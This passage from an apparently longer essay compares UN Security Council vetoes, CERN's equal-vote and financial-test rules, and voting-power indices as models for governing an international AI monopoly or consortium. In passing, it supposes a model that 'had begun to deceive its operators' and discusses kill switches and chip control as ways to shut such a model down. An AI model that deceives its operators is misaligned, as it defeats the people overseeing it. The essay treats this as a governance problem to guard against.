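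The Cold War left the Council unable to act on many conflicts. In that period the Council imposed sanctions on only two countries, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. In the 1990s vetoes blocked ten draft resolutions, fewer than in any other decade. The deadlock then returned, and according to Security Council Report, vetoes blocked 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years. Many concerned the civil war in Syria. Vetoes blocked seven drafts in 2024 alone, the most since 1986, and three in the first ten months of 2026.

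Even so, the Council has passed about ten resolutions for every proposal blocked by a veto. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026) runs to resolution 2815, from January 2026. The ten-to-one ratio understates the veto's importance, because countries often drop or weaken a draft when they expect a veto. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases in which the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action against atrocities.

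The Assembly can respond when the Council is deadlocked, but it has little power to enforce its wishes. In October 1956, after Israel invaded Egypt, Britain and France vetoed two resolutions while preparing to attack the Suez Canal. The Assembly then called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, mainly because the United States put financial pressure on them. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. This lets other countries criticise the veto but not overturn it.

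### One enlargement since 1945

The members have enlarged the Council only once. In December 1963, when UN membership had more than doubled since its founding, the Assembly voted to add four elected seats to the original six and raise the required majority from seven votes to nine. Of the permanent members, only China, which the Nationalist government still represented, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five nevertheless ratified the change, which took effect in 1965. A large majority can evidently get the great powers to accept a reform that leaves their vetoes intact.

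Reform has been much harder since then. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats, but regional rivals such as Pakistan and Italy oppose them. In 2026 Germany failed to win even a temporary seat, losing to Austria and Portugal, according to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council*. Governments have discussed reform in a dedicated forum since 2009, and in September 2024 they promised to "intensify efforts" to agree on the future of the veto. The Article 109 Coalition, launched in 2025, is campaigning for the long-delayed review conference, according to the Stimson Center (2026).

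Voluntary restraint has attracted more support. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 countries have backed them. A similar code of conduct has 130 supporters, including Britain and France. The United States, Russia and China, the only countries that have cast a veto since 1990, support neither proposal.

### What the great powers gained and what everyone else lost

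No permanent member has left the UN in more than eighty years. Even the American withdrawals of January 2026 did not include the Security Council. The veto is part of the reason, because a member that left could no longer block the decisions of those that remained. It is hard to say how much the veto contributed, since the great powers might have stayed for other reasons.

The veto prevents the Council from taking enforcement action against any of its five permanent members. The Soviet Union vetoed resolutions on its interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The United States, Britain and France vetoed a resolution on the American invasion of Panama in 1989. Ikenberry treats the UN as part of America's self-restraint after 1945, but the veto let the United States decide when the Council could restrain it.

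Connally defended the veto by arguing that a decision against a determined great power would mean war. That is a strong argument against letting the Council order an attack on a nuclear power, but a weaker one against letting it criticise or investigate one. It is weaker still when a great power uses the veto to shield an ally, as Russia did for Syria and the United States has done for Israel. The founders could have limited the veto to the use of force, as Evatt wanted, and still reduced the risk of a world war.

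The UN has survived even though it cannot act against its strongest members, but an AI monopoly with the same weakness probably would not survive, because a single defector could end it.

### Vetoes on training and deployment

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when a vote fails. On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that would have ended the UN's peacekeeping mission there in April 2027. A Russian draft to extend the mission by a year then won only three votes. Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* that the mission would therefore expire the next day, sooner than either draft proposed.

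If an AI monopoly needed its council's approval before each large training run, a veto would make it more cautious, because any permanent member could stop a run it considered dangerous. But if runs could continue until the council stopped them, a veto would make the monopoly more reckless, since the host country could block an order to shut down a model that had begun to deceive its operators.

The founders could require every major power's agreement to train or deploy a model, but let a few members order a pause that nobody could veto. Such a system could act quickly, as the Council did when South Korea was invaded, but members might abuse it. A country that was behind in AI could keep ordering pauses to catch up, or refuse to approve a useful medical model until it received more chips, much as the Soviet Union held up membership applications. The monopoly could limit the abuse of pauses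 by ending each one after a few weeks unless a majority voted to extend it.

Inspections should continue unless members vote to end them. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the 15 members supported it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The sanctions themselves had returned automatically in 2025, so no veto could stop them.

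Members of an AI monopoly could also argue over which decisions a veto covers. In 1945 the great powers declared that they could veto even the decision on whether a matter was procedural. Under a similar rule, a member of the monopoly could call a routine security update a new deployment and block it. Fixed technical thresholds, such as the amount of computing power used in training, would make this harder.

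The Security Council depends on its members for troops and money, so a great power can obstruct a decision as well as vote against it. Members of an AI monopoly would need a similar hold over the host, such as kill switches or chips kept abroad, to make their vetoes effective.

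## How CERN combines equal votes with unequal payments

Each of the 25 member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has one vote in its governing Council, although Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia. There are no permanent members with vetoes. The large payers have accepted this partly because they are free to leave. Since 1991, a committee that examines the budget before the Council votes has also protected them by counting contributions as well as countries.

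### Counting countries and counting money

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the Council decides most matters by a simple majority of the members voting. More important decisions, such as starting a new programme or expelling a member that breaks its obligations, need the votes of two thirds of all members. Every member must agree before the Council can admit a new one or change the Convention, so Estonia has the same power as Germany to block either step.

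All members also sit on the Finance Committee, which makes recommendations on money matters before the Council votes. Each member has one vote there too, but the committee's terms of reference add a financial test for some decisions (CERN, 2022).

| Decision | Members that must agree | Share of contributions that must also agree in the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a member or amending the Convention | All | No test |
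| Appointing the director-general | Two thirds of all | No test |
| Setting each member's share of the costs | Two thirds of all | 51% of the total |
| A project outside the regular spending plan | Two thirds of all | 70% of those present and 51% of the total |
| The annual budget | Two thirds of those voting | 70% of those present and 51% of the total |
| Awarding a contract | Simple majority, in the committee | No test |

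In the 70 percent test, a member that abstains counts as voting against.

The Council can overrule the committee. If the committee twice fails to recommend a proposal, the Council may vote on it anyway, and there each country has one vote regardless of its contribution (CERN, 2023). The financial test therefore depends partly on custom. CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* (2002) noted that in practice the Council had not contradicted the committee, and called for this to continue.

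### How CERN sets the payments

Each member pays according to its net national income, which is roughly what its people and companies earn in a year after allowing for wear on buildings and machines. CERN averages the latest three years with available figures, so one bad year does not change a country's share much. The *Scale of contributions for 2011*, for example, used income figures from 2007 to 2009.

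The Convention requires a new scale of contributions every three years, but CERN now calculates one every year, and no national legislature has to ratify it. Each country's share, and with it the country's weight in the financial test, therefore adjusts to changes in its economy much faster than IMF quotas do.

The original text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), limited each country's contribution to 25 percent of the cost of the basic programme. Amendments that took effect in 1971 removed that limit and let the Council decide whether to set one for each programme. The Council can also reduce a country's payment in special circumstances, such as a low income per person. A country that joins late pays extra towards what the others have already built, and this money reduces the older members' payments.

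### Who could outvote whom in 2026

CERN's table of contributions for 2026 shows members paying 1.23 billion Swiss francs between them. Germany pays 251.9 million and Estonia 2.1 million.

| | Votes out of 25 | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 (4%) | 20.4% |
| Estonia | 1 (4%) | 0.2% |
| The 13 smallest payers | 13, a simple majority | 12.5% |
| The 17 smallest payers | 17, a two-thirds majority | 22.7% |
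| The six largest payers | 6 | 70.2% |

In a simple majority vote, 13 countries that pay an eighth of the budget could outvote 12 that pay the rest. The financial test prevents this where it applies. If every member is present, Germany and any one of Britain, France or Italy can together stop the committee from recommending a budget. Germany and Italy would only just succeed, since the other 23 members pay 69.9 percent, slightly less than the required share. The nine smallest payers could also block the budget, although they pay less than 6 percent of it, because the other 16 countries are one short of a two-thirds majority. A budget therefore needs broad support from both large and small payers.

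The large payers' position has weakened as CERN has grown, because most of the countries that joined later have small shares. Among the twelve founders, the seven smallest payers were enough for a simple majority and were to supply 19 percent of the money. The 2002 draft resolution cited expected membership growth as one reason to extend the financial test to more decisions. The extension was supposed to apply only until CERN had built its next large machine, but CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) shows it still in use 18 years after that machine started up.

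The safeguard has a gap because no financial test applies when two thirds of the members vote to change the Finance Committee's terms of reference. On paper, the 17 smallest payers could therefore abolish the test, but they would gain little if Germany and Britain responded by leaving.

### Why the founders could accept equal votes

In the late 1940s, no single European government would pay for accelerators that could compete with American ones. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) describes how physicists who wanted these machines found allies among politicians looking for projects that would show European unity. Pierre Auger, the head of natural sciences at UNESCO, chose scientific consultants as individuals instead of asking governments to send representatives. These consultants worked out what to build before formal negotiations began.

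Governments then committed in stages. Eleven signed an agreement in February 1952 to set up a provisional organisation, which was expected to cost no more than 250,000 dollars. Britain remained formally an observer, but in January 1953 its chief research official, Ben Lockspeiser, took a leading part in the talks on the Convention and on each country's share of the costs. By then the planners expected the laboratory to cost about 120 million francs over seven years.

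Equal votes were also common. Forethought reports that about 45 percent of international organisations after the Second World War used majority voting with equal votes, while about 20 percent used weighted votes. Technical bodies had begun using majority votes in the nineteenth century because, like CERN, they had narrow powers and experts who accepted defeat more readily than diplomats did.

Whether or not any of the large payers asked for weighted votes, other parts of the Convention protected them. Besides benefiting from the 25 percent ceiling, they could refuse to pay for supplementary programmes and could leave after seven years. Their shares also counted heavily in deciding whether CERN would exist, though not in Council votes afterwards. The Convention would take effect only once seven countries, including Switzerland, had ratified it and their shares came to at least 75 percent.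 Britain and France were each due to pay 23.84 percent, so if either had stayed out, every other founder except Greece would have had to ratify.

### The bargain over the Large Hadron Collider

The high cost of the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide, tested this arrangement. In December 1991 the Council called the collider the right machine for CERN and, at the same session, introduced the first version of the financial test. In April 1994, 18 of the 19 members voted for a resolution supporting the collider and one abstained (CERN, 1994).

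Two months later Germany and Britain withheld their approval. A British minister explained in Hansard (1994) that they wanted France and Switzerland, the host countries, to make an additional special contribution. Thirteen votes would have been enough to approve the project, but the Council kept its June meeting technically open for months, as Physics Today reported, while the four governments argued over the amount.

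The Council approved the collider by consensus that December. Europhysics News (1995) listed the terms:

- France and Switzerland would contribute about 200 million francs extra.
- Contributions would not rise with inflation until 1998, and then by only 1 percent a year.
- Germany would keep the discount it had received after reunification, paying 22.5 percent until the end of 1998.
- Future financial decisions would need a majority of members that paid at least 70 percent of the budget.

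An earlier draft from CERN had set that threshold at two thirds, so the large payers ended up with slightly more protection.

Two countries with one vote each had obtained more money from the hosts, a tight budget and a stronger financial test because CERN could hardly afford the collider without them. Most decisions at CERN probably work this way. The Finance Committee aims for consensus, and the Council requires it for some decisions. The Council defines consensus as general support without a vote and without any member objecting.

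Germany asked for another reduction in its payments in August 1996. The other members resisted giving it a special deal, according to Physics Today (1997), and in December the Council reduced everyone's payments instead. That preserved equal treatment, but the whole laboratory lost income because one large payer had a budget problem.

### Contracts, jobs and access

Members also get some of their money back through contracts. CERN compares each country's share of contracts with its share of contributions, and can let bidders from countries that have received too little match a lower bid from elsewhere. This does not fully compensate the largest payers. For supply contracts from March 2026 to February 2027, CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* rates Germany and Britain as "poorly balanced", and France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland as "well balanced".

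Staff posts give governments even less control, because the Convention forbids employees to take instructions from any government. Access to the machines is probably more valuable than staff posts. A government that loses a vote on the budget can still send its physicists to use the collider. *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* (Favre, 2017) reports about 3,200 employees and about 13,000 scientists, engineers and technicians from other institutions.

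### Leaving, threatening to leave and losing access

Two members have left CERN, and neither departure did it lasting harm. Yugoslavia, one of the founders, left in 1961. Spain joined that year, proposed changes to the scale of contributions in 1963, and left in 1969. CERN's *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA* records the June 1982 decision to readmit Spain, with a special contribution. Spain rejoined in 1983 and is now the fifth-largest contributor.

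Britain used the possibility of leaving to press for savings. In 1984 an inquiry led by the biologist John Kendrew examined whether Britain should remain a member. It recommended staying but spending about a quarter less on particle physics. In February 1986 the CERN Council agreed to a review, and a committee under the French physicist Anatole Abragam assessed CERN's management. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who later ran CERN when it approved the collider, advised both inquiries, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Christopher Llewellyn Smith*. Stevenson reported in *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* that a funding crisis in British science still brought the country closer to withdrawal, but Britain stayed.

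Unlike the member states, Russia had no vote, since it was only an observer with a cooperation agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Council suspended its observer status. In December 2023 the Council voted to end the agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access unless they could move to institutes outside Russia. CERN kept its link with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow. It also waived Ukraine's payments and, according to CERN, raised the full members' contributions to cover the shortfall.

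The collider kept running without Russia, and Russia could not use particle physics to threaten the countries that had excluded it. But a country expelled from an AI monopoly might be able to threaten the remaining members with its own AI.

### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually want governments to jointly fund computing power and researchers that none could afford alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for one in January 2025. Its supporters hope the laboratory would keep talented researchers in Europe, make AI more trustworthy and reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. A similar argument persuaded governments to found CERN. Most versions would not create an AI monopoly, because they would add a laboratory without forbidding others.

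Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the CERN comparison in Paris in February 2025. She announced a 20-billion-euro fund for very large AI data centres, roughly fifteen times what CERN's members pay in a year, but did not specify a voting rule for the countries involved. In November 2025 the Commission started a pilot called RAISE, which pools AI resources for scientists. Its 107 million euros come from the EU's existing research programme, so it did not need a new treaty or a council like CERN's.

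Plans for an actual monopoly have not copied CERN's voting rule either. The Multinational AGI Consortium leaves its voting rules mostly unspecified, and Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" ties votes to equity. The name "CERN for AI" has so far indicated more about who would pay for a project than about who would control it.

### Why equal votes would be harder for AI

CERN's founders avoided the most sensitive technology of their time. Kowarski explains that atomic energy attracted public money but also secrecy and national rivalry. Particle physics was related closely enough to atomic energy to benefit from the money, but it was far enough from uranium fission to escape most of the secrecy. The Convention rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Britain joined CERN while continuing to build its own atomic bombs. The Baruch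 Plan, which failed, is a closer parallel to an AI monopoly because it covered the dangerous technology itself.

Because CERN publishes its results, members also lose less when they are outvoted. If the Council rejects the experiment Germany wants, German physicists can still read the results of the one it chooses. A member can stay out of some programmes, and then it doesn't pay for them and usually doesn't vote on them. It can also build its own accelerator without breaking any rule. An AI monopoly could offer outvoted members none of these protections, so they would want stronger ones.

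CERN's members are also unusually alike, since most are rich European democracies. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, cited by Forethought, predict that rich and similar countries will accept voting rules that make it easier to outvote a member. China and the United States would have much less reason to trust a majority of other countries.

CERN's pace would be a problem too. The Council took three years to go from endorsing the Large Hadron Collider to approving it. In May 2026 it asked CERN's managers to prepare a decision on the next large accelerator, and they must still find money and political support for the project. The Council hopes to decide by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*. Physicists can wait that long, but an AI project that took two years to approve a training run would be far behind by the time the run started.

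Counting both countries and their contributions in budget votes might still suit an AI monopoly, but the effect would depend on the largest member's share. Germany contributes a fifth of CERN's budget, too little to block it alone. The United States has roughly 60 percent of the combined economic output of the nine countries in Forethought's coalition. If those countries paid according to income and adopted CERN's 70 percent test, the United States could veto every budget despite having only one of the nine council votes.

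## One AI consortium under four voting rules

A member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its voting power, which is how often its vote changes the result. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, gives the example of Luxembourg, which had one of the 17 votes in the early European Community's council but no influence. A decision needed 12 votes, and the other five members had two or four each. Any combination of their votes was even, so it could never equal 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

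The nine founding countries in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" can have very different power under different voting rules.

### Counting the votes that change a result

The Banzhaf index, one of the most common measures of voting power, is calculated by listing every possible combination of yes and no votes and counting those in which a member could change the result by changing its vote. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf (1968) used this method to compare American voters in presidential elections and found that a New Yorker had 3.312 times the voting power of a citizen elsewhere in the country.

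Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has one, and a proposal needs 51. The three members can vote in eight ways, and the proposal passes in three of them: when only A and B vote yes, when only A and C do, and when all three do. A's yes is essential in all three cases, B's only in the first and C's only in the second. Dividing these counts by their total of five gives A 60 percent of the voting power and B and C 20 percent each, even though B has 49 times as many votes as C.

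The chance of passing is the share of all combinations in the same list that succeed, which here is three out of eight, or 37.5 percent.

Both measures assume that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, as if each tossed a coin. *Squaring the Circle* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) calls the assumption of independence "implausibly strong" but defends it as a way to judge a rule before anyone knows what members will vote on. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tests random voting against American and European election results and rejects it. Close results in large electorates were rarer than coin tosses would produce, so the index made voters there look more powerful than they were. The figures below therefore compare rules and do not predict how governments would vote.

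### The same nine founders under each rule

The founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If only they vote, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of yes and no votes.

The United States holds 52 of the founders' 67 points of equity, so it can make ordinary decisions alone. The other eight founders are in Luxembourg's position, because their votes can't change the outcome of those decisions however they divide their 15 points.

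According to the proposal's summary, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The United States has 78 percent of the votes, so a proposal passes only if the United States and at least five of the other eight founders agree. There are 56 ways to pick five of the eight, 28 to pick six, eight to pick seven and one to pick them all, for a total of 93 winning combinations. The American vote is essential in all of them. Canada's vote is essential only when the United States and exactly four of the other seven founders vote yes, which can happen in 35 ways, and the same is true for each of those seven. The counts add up to 93 + (8 × 35) = 373, so by this measure the United States has 93/373, or 25 percent, of the power.

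The founders could instead have one vote each and decide by simple majority, as CERN's Council does on most matters. Or they could copy the Security Council, requiring six votes of nine and giving vetoes to the three largest economies, the United States, Japan and Germany. A proposal would then need all three veto holders and at least three of the other six founders, so 42 combinations of founders could pass it. Each veto holder's vote would be essential in all 42 combinations, and each other founder's vote would be essential in ten.

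| Rule | American share of power | Share of each other founder | Chance of passing | Chance if the US votes yes | Chance if the US votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, simple majority | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | 25% | 9% | 18% | 36% | 0% |
| Equal votes, simple majority | 11% | 11% | 50% | 64% | 36% |
| Six of nine, with three vetoes | 23% | Japan and Germany 23%, the rest 5% | 8% | 16% | 0% |

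The last two columns show why the United States would resist equal votes, under which the other founders could pass 36 percent of the proposals it opposed. With a veto, it could block all of those proposals, but only 16 percent of the proposals it supported would pass, compared with 64 percent under equal votes. A veto is therefore most useful to a country that mainly wants to block proposals. New Zealand would do best with equal votes and worst with decisions by equity. It would have more power under the six-founder condition than in a council with three vetoes.

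The real Security Council is more unequal and more prone to deadlock than the nine-member version. Hosli and colleagues calculate that each permanent member has 16.7 percent of the voting power and each elected member 1.7 percent, and that 2.6 percent of possible vote combinations pass a proposal. More vetoes would make deadlock more likely. The African Union's proposal for six new permanent seats with vetoes would reduce the chance of passing to less than half a percent. If China joined the AI consortium with a veto and the threshold rose to seven votes of ten, the consortium's chance of passing a proposal would fall from 8 percent to 4 percent.

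In practice the Council passes most of what it votes on, because members negotiate first and rarely call a vote they expect to lose. A low figure means they have to bargain harder and more proposals never reach a vote.

### How far the index can be trusted

Members' shares of voting power do not show how easily a group can act. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) compares a nine-member group deciding by simple majority with one requiring all nine to agree. Each member has 11 percent of the power in both cases, but half of all possible combinations of votes pass a proposal under majority rule and only one in 512 does under unanimity.

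A related problem appears in the IMF, where the United States has 16.5 percent of the votes. Petróczy calculates that this gives it 23.3 percent of the power when a simple majority decides, but only 2.9 percent, the same as Japan, China or Germany, when a decision needs 85 percent. Most combinations that reach 85 percent do so narrowly, so losing Japan's 6 percent would defeat nearly all of them too. Yet only the United States can block such a decision by itself. Leech, in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, concludes that the United States should support simple majorities for all decisions if it wants more influence. It has kept the 85 percent rule, which suggests that it cares more about blocking changes than about how often its vote is decisive.

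Other indices can also give very different results. Abe reports that a permanent member of the Security Council has about ten times the power of an elected member on the Banzhaf index, 100 times on the Shapley-Shubik and 2.5 times on the Deegan-Packel. Abe points out that critics of a rule can choose the index that makes it look unequal, and its supporters can choose another.

The choice of index would matter for the AI consortium too. The Shapley-Shubik index measures a member's power as the chance that, when members join a proposal in random order, its arrival makes the proposal pass. On major decisions, the United States has this effect whenever it joins sixth or later, which gives it four ninths of the power, or 44 percent. Each other founder has 7 percent. The Banzhaf index gives the United States 25 percent, so an American official would prefer to cite that figure to allies and might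 cite the Shapley-Shubik figure to Congress.

### A gap in the draft treaty

All the figures for major decisions depend on the six-founder condition, but Forethought's draft treaty omits it and requires only that major decisions "are made by supermajority (⅔) vote share". The omission is probably a mistake, but a treaty with that wording would work very differently from the one in the summary.

The United States has 52 points, two thirds of 78, so it could pass any major decision alone as long as no more than 78 points carried votes. At the start, the founders would have 67. If the ten points reserved for countries in good standing also carried votes, the total would be 77, and the United States would still have control. To end that control, other countries would have to buy more than one point, or more than 11 if the reserved points did not carry votes. Shares bought by companies would make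 no difference, because companies cannot vote.

American power over major decisions would rise from 25 percent to 100 percent during this period, and each other founder's power would fall from 9 percent to zero. The project would probably make some of its most important choices then, and the United States could also rewrite the treaty before anyone else had enough votes to block the changes.

The draft is also ambiguous about whether unsold shares count towards the total. The United States controls major decisions if they are left out. If they are included, a major decision needs 66.7 points out of 100, and the United States needs 14.7 more than it has. The other founders have only 15 between them, so if their stakes were equal, every one of them would have to agree until other countries began to vote, and only one of the 512 possible combinations of votes would pass.

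Restoring the six-founder condition would solve the first problem, and adding a sentence that defines the total would solve the second. The negotiators of the original Intelsat avoided the first problem by requiring important decisions to have the American votes plus a further 12.5 percent from other members, however many votes the United States had.

### Blocs

Closely allied governments do not vote independently. Hosli and colleagues used the permanent members' votes in the General Assembly to check whether this distorted their results for the Security Council. It made almost no difference, partly because the United States, Britain and France tended to vote together and against Russia and China, so the effects largely cancelled out. The effects would be less likely to cancel out in a consortium of only American allies.

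Five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If they always voted together, they would have a majority under equal votes, and the other four would have no power. Under the rule with three vetoes, Japan and Germany could still block decisions, but the Netherlands and South Korea would never affect a result, because the five allies, Japan and Germany together have seven votes, enough to pass a proposal.

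The six-founder condition would protect the other four much better. The five allies would still need one more founder for a major decision, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block it by refusing together. The draft omits this condition, so these four would begin with no formal power over a project that could not get its chips without them.

The choice of members can therefore matter as much as the division of votes. According to Forethought, the United States insisted in the 1960s on including Japan, Canada and Australia in the Intelsat negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who were bargaining as a group.

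### Threats, payments and control of the data centres

A voting index also leaves out what members can do to one another outside the council. New Zealand and the Netherlands would each have 9 percent of the voting power on major decisions, but the Netherlands would have much more influence in practice, because it could threaten to leave and stop supplying chipmaking machines.

Strong members can also use their voting power before a vote takes place. In 2004 France presented a Security Council resolution on protecting children in armed conflict. Hosli and colleagues recount that Britain and Russia opposed the draft because it would have led to monitoring of Northern Ireland and Chechnya. After private talks, "situations of concern" replaced "armed conflicts" in the text. The Council then adopted it unanimously, so the dispute does not appear in the voting record.

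Money can also change votes. Hosli and colleagues cite a study that found American aid to a country rises by 59 percent on average when that country joins the Council as an elected member. Under the six-founder condition, the United States would need five partners for each major decision, and it could offer them chips or early access to new models. Small countries with little to bargain with besides their votes might accept the smallest offers.

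Control of the data centres could matter more than the voting rule. If the United States could ignore a vote and keep training models, its power would be close to 100 percent under all four rules. The proposal tries to prevent this with kill switches that every founder can use, but according to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". The footnote's alternative is for each founder to own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own. The United States could accept that more easily because it protects the other founders less. If one of them destroyed its chips, the project would shrink, but the American chips would keep working.

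### Which founding route leads to which rule

An actor that imposed a monopoly would most likely choose a rule like simple majority by equity and keep most of the equity itself. It might not set up a council at all, but a council it always controlled would let other countries share the costs and be consulted without limiting what it could do.

A small coalition led by one strong country would probably adopt weighted votes, with an extra condition for major decisions. Intelsat began this way. Its votes depended on telephone traffic, including long-distance domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico increased the American share. Forethought justifies the 52 percent American vote share in the AI plan by assuming that the project needs the United States, which would not accept less influence.

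Votes tend to be more equal when more parties negotiate the rules. This happened when all of Intelsat's members negotiated its permanent agreements, although the expected decline of the American lead also played a part.

General consent could lead to fully equal votes if no member was much stronger than the rest, or if the body had little power over its members. China accepted nearly equal terms in WAICO, which cannot stop anyone from developing AI. CERN is a partial exception to the pattern. A small group of countries founded it with equal votes, but none of them dominated the others.

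If general consent had to include both the United States and China, veto rights would be more likely, as they were when the great powers founded the UN. Neither country would want to give up its own frontier AI and then be outvoted on how the monopoly used the technology. The treaty with the widest consent could therefore create the council least able to make decisions.
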